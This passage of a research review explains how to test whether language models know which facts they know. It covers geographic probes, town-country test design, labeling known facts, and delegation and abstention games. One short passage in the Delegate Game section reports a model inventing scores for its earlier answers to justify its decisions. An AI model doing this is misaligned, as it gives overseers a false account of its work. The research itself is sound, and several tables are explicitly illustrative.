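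The probe usually placed the missing country in roughly the right direction relative to other countries but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features of its own, but note that the model might instead have a hierarchy of group labels that don't follow national borders.

Later work has made their result look less special. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the test on the same places with Word2Vec and similar fixed word vectors, which process a name only by averaging the vectors of its words, and reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. The language models did considerably better, but mostly because they put more places in the right country. No method ordered places well within a country. Fixed vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places that share a name, matched a language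 model with 2.8 billion parameters.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect this. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, a 2026 analysis of word co-occurrence, shows that a linear probe can recover a continuous quantity from word vectors when that quantity drives which words appear together. Nearby towns share weather, languages and institutions, so their names tend to appear near similar words, which can produce a rough map in the word vectors.

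Garg reads the evidence more favourably, even though the floor of 0.61 from spelling alone seems to support the same sceptical view. The largest Llama-2 model scores 0.91, which covers about 77 per cent of the gap between that floor and a perfect score, so the model contains a good deal of information about world geography that spelling doesn't provide. In New York City, the spelling floor is 0.33, about as high as the probes' scores, so those scores are no evidence of a city map. Garg's reading is compatible with Barenholtz's, because word associations can carry much more information than spelling without amounting to a map.

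A probe can score fairly well even on an untrained network. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), a probe recovered the latitude and longitude of Manhattan street intersections from a trained network with an R² of 0.988. The same kind of probe reached 0.534 for latitude on a network of the same design with random weights. Researchers need such controls before they can attribute a probe's result to training.

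Raw coordinates can distort a probe's results because 179 degrees east and 179 degrees west are close on the globe but far apart as numbers. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) found a stronger correlation with true longitude when it treated longitude as a circle. The prompt can also contain the information the probe is meant to find. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) used the cities from RAVEL to show that cities and countries form separate groups inside a Mistral model, but each prompt named the city's country and continent. Such prompts are fine for studying how a model arranges concepts, but they can't show what it recalls about a city.

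Some evidence suggests that models use this information to answer questions. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers shifted a model's activations away from those their probe associated with a city's true coordinates. The model then became significantly worse at completing sentences of the form "<city name> is located in the country of...". That template is close to the one used here, and the result suggests that a model sometimes names the wrong country because it represents the city's location inaccurately.

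More recent open models still have weaknesses at a fine geographic scale. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three of them coordinates in Los Angeles and London and asked for a description of each location. They compared the answers with descriptions from Airbnb listings at those locations. Before further training, the answers from gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-9B matched the real descriptions less well than randomly chosen descriptions from other listings did. Gemma-4-12B did only slightly better than random. This doesn't show that the models know nothing about these cities, because they had to interpret raw coordinates and text scored higher if it resembled an Airbnb listing. After training, models given coordinates as text were best at recalling descriptions they had seen, while those given a continuous encoding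 of location did better in parts of the city left out of training.

A probe trained to separate towns a model knows from towns it doesn't may instead learn where the towns are. If the model knows most French towns and few in Chad, "in France" predicts "known" quite well. Holding out random towns would not expose this, because the probe was trained on other French towns. Holding out whole countries removes that shortcut, though a probe could still rely on broader patterns, such as low confidence about an entire continent. Barenholtz held out whole continents for a similar reason.

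### A worked set

The design below is for an open-weight model of about 9 billion parameters. The numbers of towns to draw are design choices, but the pilot results and the numbers removed by each check are invented for illustration.

The main relation links a town to its country, and the second links it to its first-level region. The designer keeps the second relation out of all training and uses it later to test whether a signal found with country questions also works for another fact. The designer chooses 80 countries that together cover every inhabited continent, each with enough small towns in GeoNames. The country names must all begin with different tokens in the model's vocabulary, which rules out pairs such as Niger and Nigeria.

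The templates are "Gweru lies in the country of" and "Gweru lies in the administrative region of". Both put the town first, as tracing requires. The second uses "administrative region" because "province" or "state" would hint at the country. The same three completed examples, from countries outside the set, come before every question and show the model what kind of answer to give.

Each country has a list of accepted names, such as "Ivory Coast" and "Côte d'Ivoire" or "Turkey" and "Türkiye". GeoNames lists many alternative names, which are also useful for regions. *Connecting the Dots* counted both "New York" and "New York City" as correct. A researcher who reads probabilities from the next token has to add up the probabilities of all accepted names. Otherwise, a model that splits its probability between two names will look unsure of the fact.

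The pilot uses 100 towns from each of five population bands, with no more than three from any one country in a band. That makes 500 towns and 1,000 questions. The pilot towns first pass the same checks as the main set, since errors on ambiguous names would make a band look harder than it is.

| Population (illustrative results) | Towns | Country right | Region right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 million | 100 | 96 | 78 |
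| 100,000 to 1 million | 100 | 87 | 55 |
| 20,000 to 100,000 | 100 | 68 | 34 |
| 5,000 to 20,000 | 100 | 52 | 19 |
| 1,000 to 5,000 | 100 | 31 | 8 |

Accuracy on the country question falls within the target of 40 to 70 per cent in the third and fourth bands. With 100 towns, the standard error is about 5 points, so the true accuracy in the third band could easily be 60 or 75 per cent, either of which would be usable. Accuracy on the region question is below the target in these bands, but asking more questions can make up for that.

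The designer discards the pilot towns and draws new ones from the two chosen bands, 15 per band from each of the 80 countries. This gives 2,400 candidates, which go through three checks.

| Check (illustrative counts) | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates drawn | – | 2,400 |
| Another place of the same name has more than half the population | 430 | 1,970 |
| The region has the same name as the town, as with Tarija | 190 | 1,780 |
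| Disputed territory, or GeoNames and Wikidata disagree | 80 | 1,700 |

The researcher then uses the classifier that guesses countries from spelling to label the 1,700 towns, but keeps them all in the set. If the classifier places 425 of them correctly, the researcher can report every result both for all the towns and for the 1,275 it got wrong.

Next, the designer sets aside 16 whole countries, chosen to cover several continents, which contain about 340 of the towns. Of the 1,360 towns in the other 64 countries, three quarters are for training probes and a quarter for testing them on new towns. Only the test towns receive the region question. If accuracy in the main set matches the pilot, the blocks look like this:

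| Block | Countries | Questions | Expected right | Expected wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, country | 64 | 1,020 | 612 | 408 |
| New towns, country | 64 | 340 | 204 | 136 |
| New countries, country | 16 | 340 | 204 | 136 |
| New relation, region | 80 | 680 | 180 | 500 |

The set has 2,380 questions about 1,700 towns. For a true AUROC of 0.70, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of about 0.028 for each of the two smaller country blocks and 0.024 for the region block. These figures are somewhat too low because towns in the same country, like the Colombian municipalities in SimpleQA, are not independent. The researcher can reduce the problem by repeating the analysis five times, with a different 16 countries held out each time, until every country has been held out.

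The designer should also check how the errors are spread across countries. If a model is right about every Polish town and wrong about every town in Chad, neither country helps show whether it can tell the facts it knows from those it doesn't. Countries with few right or few wrong answers may need towns from a different population band, such as smaller ones in Poland and larger ones in Chad.

The model should place about 408 of the 680 test towns in the right country but only 180 in the right region. If it never gets the region right without the country, there are about 228 towns for which it knows the country but not the region. Both questions about a town use the same name, so an unfamiliar name alone can't explain why the model would be confident about the country and doubtful about the region.

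For patching, each town also needs a partner from a different country, and the two towns' names must have the same number of tokens. Pairing the 340 towns in the held-out countries at random would give 170 pairs, of which about 82 would combine a known town with an unknown one. If the researcher waits for the baseline labels and then matches known towns with unknown ones, there could be up to 136 such pairs, or fewer if some towns have no match of the right length.

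## Deciding which answers a given model knows

The 1,700 towns in the worked set can be labeled known or unknown only for a particular model, after it has answered the questions about them. The simplest baseline test is to ask each question once and mark the answer right or wrong, but a single answer is weak evidence of whether the model knows the fact.

A model may answer correctly by guessing or by inferring the answer from the town's name, and it may answer wrongly because of how the program picks words. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. Sampling draws a token at random, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest ones. At temperature 1, the draw follows the model's own probabilities. If a model asked which country Tarija is in gives "Bolivia" a probability of 0.6 and "Argentina" 0.4, it is right every time under greedy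 decoding but wrong in 40 per cent of samples at temperature 1.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) notes that rewording a question can change the model's answer, and that greedy decoding can miss the most probable complete answer because it chooses one token at a time.

### From answers to labels

A sturdier baseline test has these steps:

1. Fix the instructions and examples, and tell the model to answer every question.
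2. Write several wordings of the question that all put the town first.
3. Collect several answers to each wording.
4. Mark the answers against a list of accepted names.
5. Apply one rule to all refusals and partly right answers.
6. Check the reference answer wherever the model keeps giving the same different one, since either could be wrong.
7. Turn the counts into labels by a rule chosen before looking at the self-assessments.

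The counts below are invented and assume four wordings with eight answers each. A town is known if more than half of the answers to each wording are right, and unknown if fewer than half of the answers to each wording are right. Any other town is mixed.

| Town | Right answers per wording, out of 8 | Total | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gweru | 8, 8, 7, 8 | 31 of 32 | known |
| Tarija | 8, 7, 2, 7 | 24 of 32 | mixed |
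| Osh | 1, 0, 0, 2 | 3 of 32 | unknown |

If the researcher had used only the first wording, Tarija would have looked as well known as Gweru.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, followed a similar procedure with 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They collected eight answers per question at temperature 1 and counted a fact as known only if more than half of the gradable answers to each of four questions were right. Two of the questions asked for the fact in the direction of the source text and two in reverse. They found no significant difference between wordings in 104 comparisons, but these compared overall results, so rewording could still have improved results on some facts and worsened them on others.

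Their rule for refusals would be risky in a self-knowledge test. They divided the number of right answers by the number of right and wrong ones, ignoring refusals and partly right answers. Three right answers, one wrong, two partly right and two refusals give a score of 0.75, but one right answer and seven refusals give a perfect score of 1. The ignored replies made up less than 5 per cent of their data, so the rule did little harm there. But a model trained to be cautious may refuse mostly on questions it can't answer, and ignoring those refusals would make it look more knowledgeable. It is safer to repeat the question after a refusal, count a second refusal as not right, and report how often this happens.

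Dropping questions without gradable answers can also distort the set. When Calderon and colleagues tried dropping every fact with even one such question, they lost about 10 per cent of the facts for the frontier models and 46 per cent for the smallest Gemma model. They settled on a milder rule that removed 1 to 4 per cent for nearly all models.

### How many answers to collect

If a model is right in 5 of 10 samples, its true rate of right answers could be far from 50 per cent. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a proportion, gives the range of plausible rates. For a share p of right answers among n samples, the 95 per cent interval is:

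[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Right answers | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 to 28% |
| 5 of 10 | 24 to 76% |
| 10 of 10 | 72 to 100% |
| 16 of 32 | 34 to 66% |
| 32 of 32 | 89 to 100% |

A model that gets a question wrong a quarter of the time can still answer it correctly in ten samples out of ten. Labels are least reliable near the threshold. If a model answers a question correctly 60 per cent of the time, and the rule counts an answer as known when more than half the samples are correct, the label will be wrong about 41 per cent of the time with eight samples and about 17 per cent with 32.

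Calderon and colleagues justified using eight samples by redrawing their data 1,000 times. The estimated share of facts above the threshold had a 90 per cent range less than one percentage point wide. This supports using eight samples to estimate overall shares, because errors in opposite directions largely cancel out across 2,150 facts. But a test of self-knowledge compares a label with a self-assessment for each question, so the errors don't cancel out.

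With an open-weight model, the researcher can avoid most of the sampling for the worked set. The country names all begin with different tokens, so the total probability of the accepted first tokens nearly equals the share of right answers that unlimited sampling at temperature 1 would give. The only variation left is between wordings. A few sampled answers are still useful to check that the model finishes the name.

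### Four classes of knowledge

The best-known graded labels come from Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*. To study how further training on new facts affects a model, they first had to establish which facts it already knew. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google model, and EntityQuestions, a collection of template questions built from Wikidata.

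For each question, they wrote ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen examples of the same kind of question. From each prompt, they generated one greedy answer and 16 samples at temperature 0.5, for 170 answers per question. As a check on the classes, the last column below gives the accuracy of five versions of the model after brief further training on other questions.

| Class | Rule | Example | Accuracy after training |
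|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All greedy answers right | Who founded Science of Mind? | 95.0–98.7% |
| Maybe known | Some greedy answers right | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 52.9–69.9% |
| Weakly known | No greedy answer right, but at least one sample is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 6.5–14.1% |
| Unknown | No answer right | Where is Benedict located? | 0.4–1.8% |

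The model's later accuracy is higher on the classes it is supposed to know better, which is good evidence that the classes measure something real. The unknown class became less reliable when Gekhman and colleagues used fewer than ten prompts. In a preliminary comparison, it was also better than a low P(True) for the correct answer at identifying questions the model would later fail.

They group the first three classes together as "known" because they reason that even an occasional right answer shows some association with the fact. A self-knowledge test should not do this, because the model nearly always gets weakly known facts wrong. The rule also counts lucky guesses as knowledge. If a model knows only that a town is in Africa and gives the right country a 2 per cent chance in each sample, it will name that country at least once in 160 samples about 96 per cent of the time.

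*Inside-Out* shows how much difference the rule can make. Its three models answered an average of 21 per cent of questions correctly under greedy decoding, but produced a right answer at least once in about 1,000 attempts on an average of 44 per cent. The paper suggests that a model could be guessing when it produces the right answer but fails to identify it as correct.

The shares in each class vary greatly between geographic relations. These percentages come from the 2024 study's counts for its training questions.

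| Question | Highly known | Maybe known | Weakly known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which country is ___ located in? | 56% | 33% | 6% | 5% |
| What is the capital of ___? | 61% | 24% | 7% | 8% |
| Where is ___ located? | 7% | 33% | 20% | 40% |
| All 12 relations | 24% | 25% | 17% | 34% |

"Where is ___ located?" looks like the best source of unknown items, but some of its difficulty probably comes from how answers are marked. The reference answer for Benedict is Hubbard County, which is in Minnesota, so exact matching would mark "Minnesota" wrong although it is true. Several other American states have a place called Benedict. *Inside-Out* rejected the question for this kind of ambiguity, and the country and capital questions because they have few possible answers, which makes them easy to guess.

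### Labels, classes or shares

A yes-or-no label is the simplest to use with AUROC, but it treats a town that the model places correctly 55 per cent of the time the same as one it always places correctly. Using more than two classes keeps some of the information about how often the model is right. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) uses three, for facts that a model gets right always, sometimes or never.

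Class sizes depend on the prompts as well as the model. Adding a prompt can only move facts out of the "always" and "never" classes, so more facts fall between the two as prompts are added. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports 46.6 per cent of its facts as highly known using 20 prompt variations, compared with 24 per cent in the 2024 study. The two studies used different models, facts and prompts, so these figures are not directly comparable.

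The continuous share of right answers keeps the most information, and a researcher can use it to compare a stated confidence of 70 per cent with how often the model is right about that town. Teplica and colleagues used this share as the target for their probe. But small differences in it are mostly noise unless there are many samples.

Researchers can get cleaner groups by dropping the questions a model answers correctly only some of the time, but this probably makes the test easier. In the 2024 study's data, keeping only the highly known and unknown facts would remove 42 per cent of the questions. The model would then only have to distinguish facts it always recalls from facts it never produces, so a high AUROC would be weak evidence of how well it judges doubtful cases. The best practice is to store the share of correct answers for every question, use a majority label for the main score,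 and report the score without the intermediate questions as an extra result.

### Correcting for luck

A researcher can estimate how many right answers in a multiple-choice test are luck. If a model either knows the answer or picks evenly among m options, its accuracy a depends on the share k of questions it knows:

a = k + (1 − k)/m, so k = (a − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

With four options and 62.5 per cent accuracy, k is (0.625 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.5. Out of 1,000 questions, the model knows 500 and guesses 125 of the other 500 correctly. A fifth of its 625 right answers are therefore lucky guesses.

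The calculation fails if the model doesn't guess evenly among the options. It may know that a town is in West Africa and rule out two of the four. Or it may falsely believe, for example, that Maradi is in Nigeria, and pick that option every time. The same 62.5 per cent accuracy could then correspond to a very different number of known answers.

| When the model doesn't know, it | Share known | Right answers due to luck |
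|---|---|---|
| picks evenly among four options | 50% | 20% |
| rules out two wrong options, then picks evenly | 25% | 60% |
| always picks a wrong option | 62.5% | none |

For questions without options, the researcher can replace 1/m with an estimate of how often an informed guess succeeds. The spelling classifier in the worked set correctly placed 425 of 1,700 towns (25 per cent). If the language model guesses about as well and is 60 per cent accurate, it knows the answer for roughly 47 per cent of the towns.

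The correction gives only a total and can't show which answers were guesses. Repeating the questions helps if the guesses vary. A model that guesses at random among four options each time has about a 3 per cent chance of being right in more than half of eight attempts. But a model that correctly infers "Japan" from the sound of a name will give the same answer every time, so repetition won't reveal the guess.

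### Marking the answers

Exact matching accepts an answer only if it is identical to the reference, usually after ignoring differences such as capitalization. It therefore rejects "Plurinational State of Bolivia" when the reference is "Bolivia". Substring matching accepts any reply that contains the reference, so it accepts that answer, but it also accepts "Romania" for "Oman", "Somalia" for "Mali", and "Nigeria" for "Niger". Requiring whole words fixes these cases but still accepts "Equatorial Guinea" for "Guinea", or a reply that says a town is not in Guinea.

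Exact matching can reject most of the right answers even when most of the answers it rejects are wrong. When Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 answers that it had rejected in the 2024 study, 90 were wrong, 6 were paraphrases of the right answer, and 4 were more or less specific than the reference. In *Inside-Out*, however, exact matching found only 19 to 40 per cent of the right answers, depending on the relation. *Inside-Out* also drew 1,000 samples per question, which probably turned up many unusual versions of the same name.

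In that study, exact matching was still 98 to 99 per cent accurate overall. But wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about 60 to 1, so a grader that rejected every answer would have scored about 98 per cent. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to judge a grader.

*Inside-Out* used another language model, Qwen2.5 14B, as the grader. It came from a different family than the models under test and followed a short decision procedure, with a separate label for faulty reference answers. The researchers checked 1,080 of its decisions by hand. Between 91 and 100 per cent of the answers it accepted were correct, depending on the relation, and they found no correct answer that it had rejected. Calderon and colleagues found that graders based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 98.2 per cent of 4,160 replies. The graders' accuracy may be lower than that, since both can make the same mistake.

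Like mistakes in the answer key, marking errors lower the measured self-knowledge. Suppose a tenth of the answers marked wrong are actually right, and the model is as confident in them as in its other right answers. Comparing these answers with the other right answers would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, so a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.77.

When the answers are countries, a list of accepted names is better than a model grader because it takes little compute and gives the same result every time. The researcher can send only the unmatched answers to a model and check a sample of its decisions by hand. The reference answers need a separate check for errors, as the corrections in SimpleQA Verified showed.

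### Facts a model stores but does not produce

A model may fail every baseline question about a fact and still have information about it in its activations. *Inside-Out* measures this by ranking possible answers to each question. A question's score is the share of its right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer ranks higher. The paper compares rankings from the model's outputs, including P(True), with rankings from a probe trained on the model's activations.

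One study tested Llama, Mistral and Gemma models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. A probe of the models' internal states scored on average 40 per cent higher, in relative terms, than the best output-based method. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma but only 14 per cent for Llama.

One question was who makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Output probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three pairs, P(True) in five and the probe in all eight.

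When none of the 1,000 samples matched the reference answer, the researchers added it by hand. In 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked this answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it. Under stricter conditions, including a requirement that no sample give the right answer in any wording, the figure was 7.2 per cent.

This is fairly strong evidence that activations contain information that the answers don't reveal, but the probe may be detecting more than knowledge of the fact. It was trained on right answers that were greedy outputs identical to the reference, and on wrong answers sampled very randomly, at temperature 2. It could therefore have learned to favour answers phrased like a reference answer, and the answers added by hand are phrased exactly that way.

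Calderon and colleagues found a similar gap without using activations. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the original Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears. By this measure, frontier models stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent when they answered directly. Models with built-in step-by-step reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the stored facts they had missed. The passage may have helped some models infer an answer they had not stored, although the researchers tried to remove guessable facts. They also defined recall strictly, so a model that fails only the reverse question counts as failing to recall the fact.

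The gap between storage and direct recall was widest for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least-viewed pages but directly recalled only 63.3 per cent of those. For the most-viewed pages, it stored 99.5 per cent and directly recalled 84.6 per cent of those. Choosing rarer towns may therefore produce many errors on facts that a strong model has stored.

Such towns should still count as unknown items, because self-knowledge is defined here as knowing whether the model will answer correctly. But if a model claims to know where Osh is and then wrongly answers "Uzbekistan", it may have stored the fact and failed to retrieve it, as happens to people when a name is on the tip of their tongue. Researchers can find these cases with an additional multiple-choice test and report them separately, without changing the main labels.

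### Errors on facts a model knows

Models also make mistakes on facts that they reliably get right in other circumstances. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separated these errors from ignorance. They collected one greedy answer and five sampled answers per question from three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They counted a model as knowing a fact if all six answers were right and as ignorant of it if none were, and excluded questions with mixed results.

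They then asked the known questions again with different prompts. Some prompts told the model to be accurate or used the style of a fictional person. Another described a weak student taking a hard test, and the most extreme included wrong answers to other questions. The models made errors on 4 to 24 per cent of the facts they had seemed to know. Even the request for accuracy led to errors on 4 to 12 per cent. Mistral, for example, had correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean but now placed it in the Pacific.

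Some of these errors may reflect imperfect labels. When a model answers correctly six times out of six, the 95 per cent interval for its accuracy is 61 to 100 per cent, so the known group probably includes some facts that the models don't reliably get right. The researchers also looked for the reference answer in the first five tokens, so a correct but wordier reply could have counted as an error. But when they added an instruction to ignore problems in the text, the models corrected 9 to 51 per cent of the errors on known facts and only 1 to 3 per cent of those due to ignorance. This difference suggests that the two groups are distinct.

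Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) report in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* that models can make these errors with high certainty, even when they have the correct knowledge. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that disappear when the question is rephrased from errors that persist, and treats a fact as accessible if any tested condition produces the right answer. This criterion is useful for finding out what a model could recall, but too lenient for predicting what it will answer in a particular test.

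Simhi and colleagues also found that the labels differ between models. In TriviaQA, both models in a pair knew about 80 per cent of the questions that at least one of them knew, and in another collection the figure was about 60 per cent. Further training can also change the labels for a single model. When Park and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for self-knowledge, its trivia accuracy rose from 35.67 to 51.20 per cent, so labels made before the training would have been wrong for at least 15 per cent of the questions.

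The baseline test has to use the same version of the model as the self-assessment, with the same examples, reasoning setting and general instructions. If the baseline prompt gives three solved examples and the self-assessment prompt describes a difficult exam, a mismatch between the two results may only show that the model's answers depend on the prompt.

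## Asking the model about its knowledge and scoring the reply

Once the baseline test has labelled the towns for a particular model, the researcher needs the model's own assessment of whether it knows each one. The methods for getting this rest on different assumptions and often give different results. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, name this variety as one reason why studies differ on whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge. The choice of score also matters, because some scores rise when the questions get easier, even if the model is no better at judging its own answers.

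### Five forms of self-assessment

| Form | Example prompt | What the researcher records |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Gweru: can you name the country this town lies in? | The claim |
| Stated percentage | Gweru: how likely are you to name its country correctly, from 0 to 100 per cent? | The number |
| Token probability | Same as for yes or no | The probability of "yes" compared with "no" |
| Abstention under a penalty | Gweru: name its country or pass. Right +1, wrong −1, pass 0. | Answered or passed |
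| Delegation | Gweru: name its country or leave the question to your teammate. | Answered or delegated |

A yes-or-no question is the simplest form, and its one-word reply suits activation patching. Park and colleagues ask "Do you know the answer to the following question?" in a separate conversation. This form fails if the model says yes whether or not it knows the answer. On trivia questions, Gemini 3 Flash claimed to know 97 per cent of the answers it got right, but also 88 per cent of those it got wrong. The word "know" is also vague, because one model may say yes when it has a rough idea and another only when it is certain. Asking whether the model can name the country is closer to what the baseline test measures.

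Models asked for a percentage tend to use only a few numbers, so their replies lose some of the finer distinctions that a percentage should allow. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models on three datasets and found that the three most common values made up 78.2 to 92.1 per cent of the replies. If a model gives 95 for most towns, most comparisons between a right and a wrong answer are ties, which pulls the AUROC towards 0.5. A scale from 0 to 20 worked better than the usual 0 to 100. Asking for a percentage also assumes that a model can express its uncertainty as a number, when it may only be imitating how confident people sound in similar texts.

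With an open-weight model, the researcher can read the probabilities behind the yes-or-no reply:

confidence = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

The probabilities behind a model's yes-or-no claim contain information that the single word leaves out. In Park and colleagues' data, the claims of a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters barely separated its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.54, compared with 0.67 for the probabilities behind those claims. According to Steyvers and Peters, studies consistently find that token probabilities separate right from wrong answers better than stated confidence does.

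Researchers can also use the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers. They often summarise these as entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread. With four answer options, entropy is 2 bits when all are equally likely and about 0.24 bits when one has 97 per cent and the others 1 per cent each. This isn't quite a self-assessment, because a model may divide its probability among several answers without being able to report that it is unsure. Many commercial models don't return token probabilities, and a model that reasons first usually gives its final token a probability close to 1. In these cases, the researcher can ask the yes-or-no question 20 times and use the share of yes replies.

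Abstention under a penalty makes the required confidence explicit. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and a pass earns nothing, then answering pays when the chance p of being right satisfies

p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

A penalty of 1 point therefore makes answering worthwhile when the model is more than 50 per cent confident, a penalty of 3 when it is more than 75 per cent confident, and a penalty of 9 when it is more than 90 per cent confident. This form assumes that the model adjusts to the penalty. The researcher can check this by running the questions at all three penalties and seeing whether the model passes more often as the penalty rises. If it doesn't, it probably has a fixed habit of answering or passing. A model that passes often under a high penalty isn't necessarily underconfident, since passing may be the best strategy.

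In delegation, the teammate's accuracy serves the same purpose as the penalty. Suppose a model knows 60 of 100 towns and its teammate is right half the time. A model with perfect self-knowledge would answer the 60 towns it knows and delegate the other 40, for an expected team score of 80, compared with 60 for answering everything and 50 for delegating everything. The form fails if the model misjudges the teammate, assumes the teammate finds the same towns hard, or is reluctant to delegate at all.

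These forms can give conflicting results for the same model. Park and colleagues compared three measures for each trivia question: whether the model's answer was right, whether it claimed to know the answer, and whether it still answered when the prompt allowed "I don't know". In three Qwen models without special training, the three measures agreed on only 29 to 35 per cent of the questions, while three coin tosses would agree 25 per cent of the time. A study should therefore use at least two forms.

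### The Delegate Game

Christopher Ackerman's *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025, revised 2026) tests delegation in detail. Ackerman adapted a method psychologists use to test metacognition in animals, which lets the animals opt out of trials when they are uncertain. The aim was to avoid relying on what models say about themselves, since their training text is full of human introspection they can imitate.

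Ackerman tested 17 models released between February 2024 and August 2025. Each model first took a baseline test. The prompt for the Delegate Game then listed 50 earlier questions with the model's own answers, not marked right or wrong, and showed which questions its simulated teammate had answered correctly. For each new question, the model could answer or delegate to the teammate, with the goal of getting the team as many correct answers as possible.

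The questions were 447 four-option science problems from GPQA, which test reasoning, and 500 short-answer factual questions from SimpleQA. Ackerman also made a short-answer version of the science questions and a multiple-choice version of the factual ones, for which Claude Opus 4 wrote the wrong options. The models' average baseline accuracy ranged from 30 to 75 per cent on multiple-choice questions and from 9 to 42 per cent on short-answer questions, so every model made plenty of errors.

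The main score was a partial correlation between baseline correctness and the decision to answer. A partial correlation measures how closely two things are related after removing what other variables can predict. Here, those variables were surface cues to difficulty: the question's length, its share of non-alphabetic characters, its subject, and either human-rated difficulty (for the science questions) or answer type (for the factual ones). For models that return token probabilities, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would answer correctly.

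Many models had a statistically significant correlation, but the highest across all models and question sets was only about 0.3. Few models succeeded on all four sets. Newer models generally did better, though this trend narrowly missed statistical significance on the multiple-choice factual questions.

Baseline correctness is an imperfect measure of what a model could have noticed about itself. If a model is confidently wrong about Osh, its decision to answer may match its internal confidence perfectly and still count against it. Ackerman therefore also correlated decisions with the entropy of the baseline answers, using the multiple-choice questions and the models that return probabilities. The correlation was significant for most of these models, and the highest was nearly 0.5. This suggests that models have an internal confidence signal and use it to some extent. The signal was mediocre,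 as the probability of the baseline answer separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.5 to 0.75.

Some of the weakness comes from the labels. The baseline test recorded one answer per question, or the most common or most probable one, and nearly 30 per cent of the models' answers in the game differed from the recorded answer. A model might therefore correctly judge that it can answer a question in the game even though the baseline test labelled that question unknown.

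The models also showed weaknesses in how they decided whether to answer or delegate. Some rarely delegated even to a teammate who had been right every time, and OpenAI's models almost always leaned towards answering. Several models delegated factual questions with numerical answers more often than other questions, although they did better than average on them. When the prompt let Claude Opus 4.1 explain itself, it sometimes invented a score for its earlier answers. It once claimed to have answered 11 of 50 correctly to justify delegating, and another time claimed 32 of 50 to justify answering.

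Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet used delegation well enough for the team to beat both the model alone and the teammate alone. The margin was 5.4 percentage points on the original science questions and 8.6 on the original factual ones. The other models would have done at least as well by always answering or always delegating, depending on the teammate's accuracy.

Ackerman also compared delegation with two simpler forms of self-assessment. In the first, the models stated their confidence as a percentage range. Their stated confidence was usually more closely related to the surface cues, and less closely to entropy, than their decisions in the delegation game were. The second was a "Pass Game" with 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Its results were broadly similar to those with a teammate, except that passing depended more on how hard the model thought people would find the question.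 These comparisons are moderate evidence in favour of delegation, although it is cumbersome because every prompt has to include the teammate's record.

Generating a possible answer might affect the decision, because the answer competes with the word for delegating as the next token. In another version, models first chose only whether to answer or delegate, and saw the question again later if they had chosen to answer. The effect shrank but generally remained. This version is better for tracing because the output is always one of two tokens.

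### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's other game tests whether a model can anticipate which answer it would give. The prompt repeats a baseline question and says the model's previous answer was wrong, which may or may not be true, but doesn't show that answer. If the model had placed Osh in Uzbekistan, it would have to anticipate that answer and choose another country.

Since any change to a prompt alters some answers, Ackerman also ran a neutral version with the message that the response had been "lost in transmission". The score compares the two rates of change:

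(change in the game − change in the neutral version) / (100% − change in the neutral version)

A model that changes 20 per cent of its answers in the neutral version and 50 per cent in the game scores 30/80, or 0.375. Many models scored above zero, but even the best changed their answers only about half as much as they should have.

A model could also change its answers by choosing at random, picking an implausible option or making its choices noisier. Ackerman looked for signs of each in the models that return token probabilities. The models were right more often than chance on questions they had previously got wrong, which counts against random choice. Most tended to switch to the option they had previously given the second-highest probability, which counts against implausible choices. But several models had higher entropy in the game, which is consistent with added noise. Only GPT-4.1,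 GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every check on both multiple-choice sets.

Even for these three, the model may be avoiding the most tempting option because it read that some answer was wrong, without treating that answer as its own. A simple control would be to attribute the wrong answer to a different model. If the tested model then switched just as often, the game would be weak evidence that it anticipates its own behaviour.

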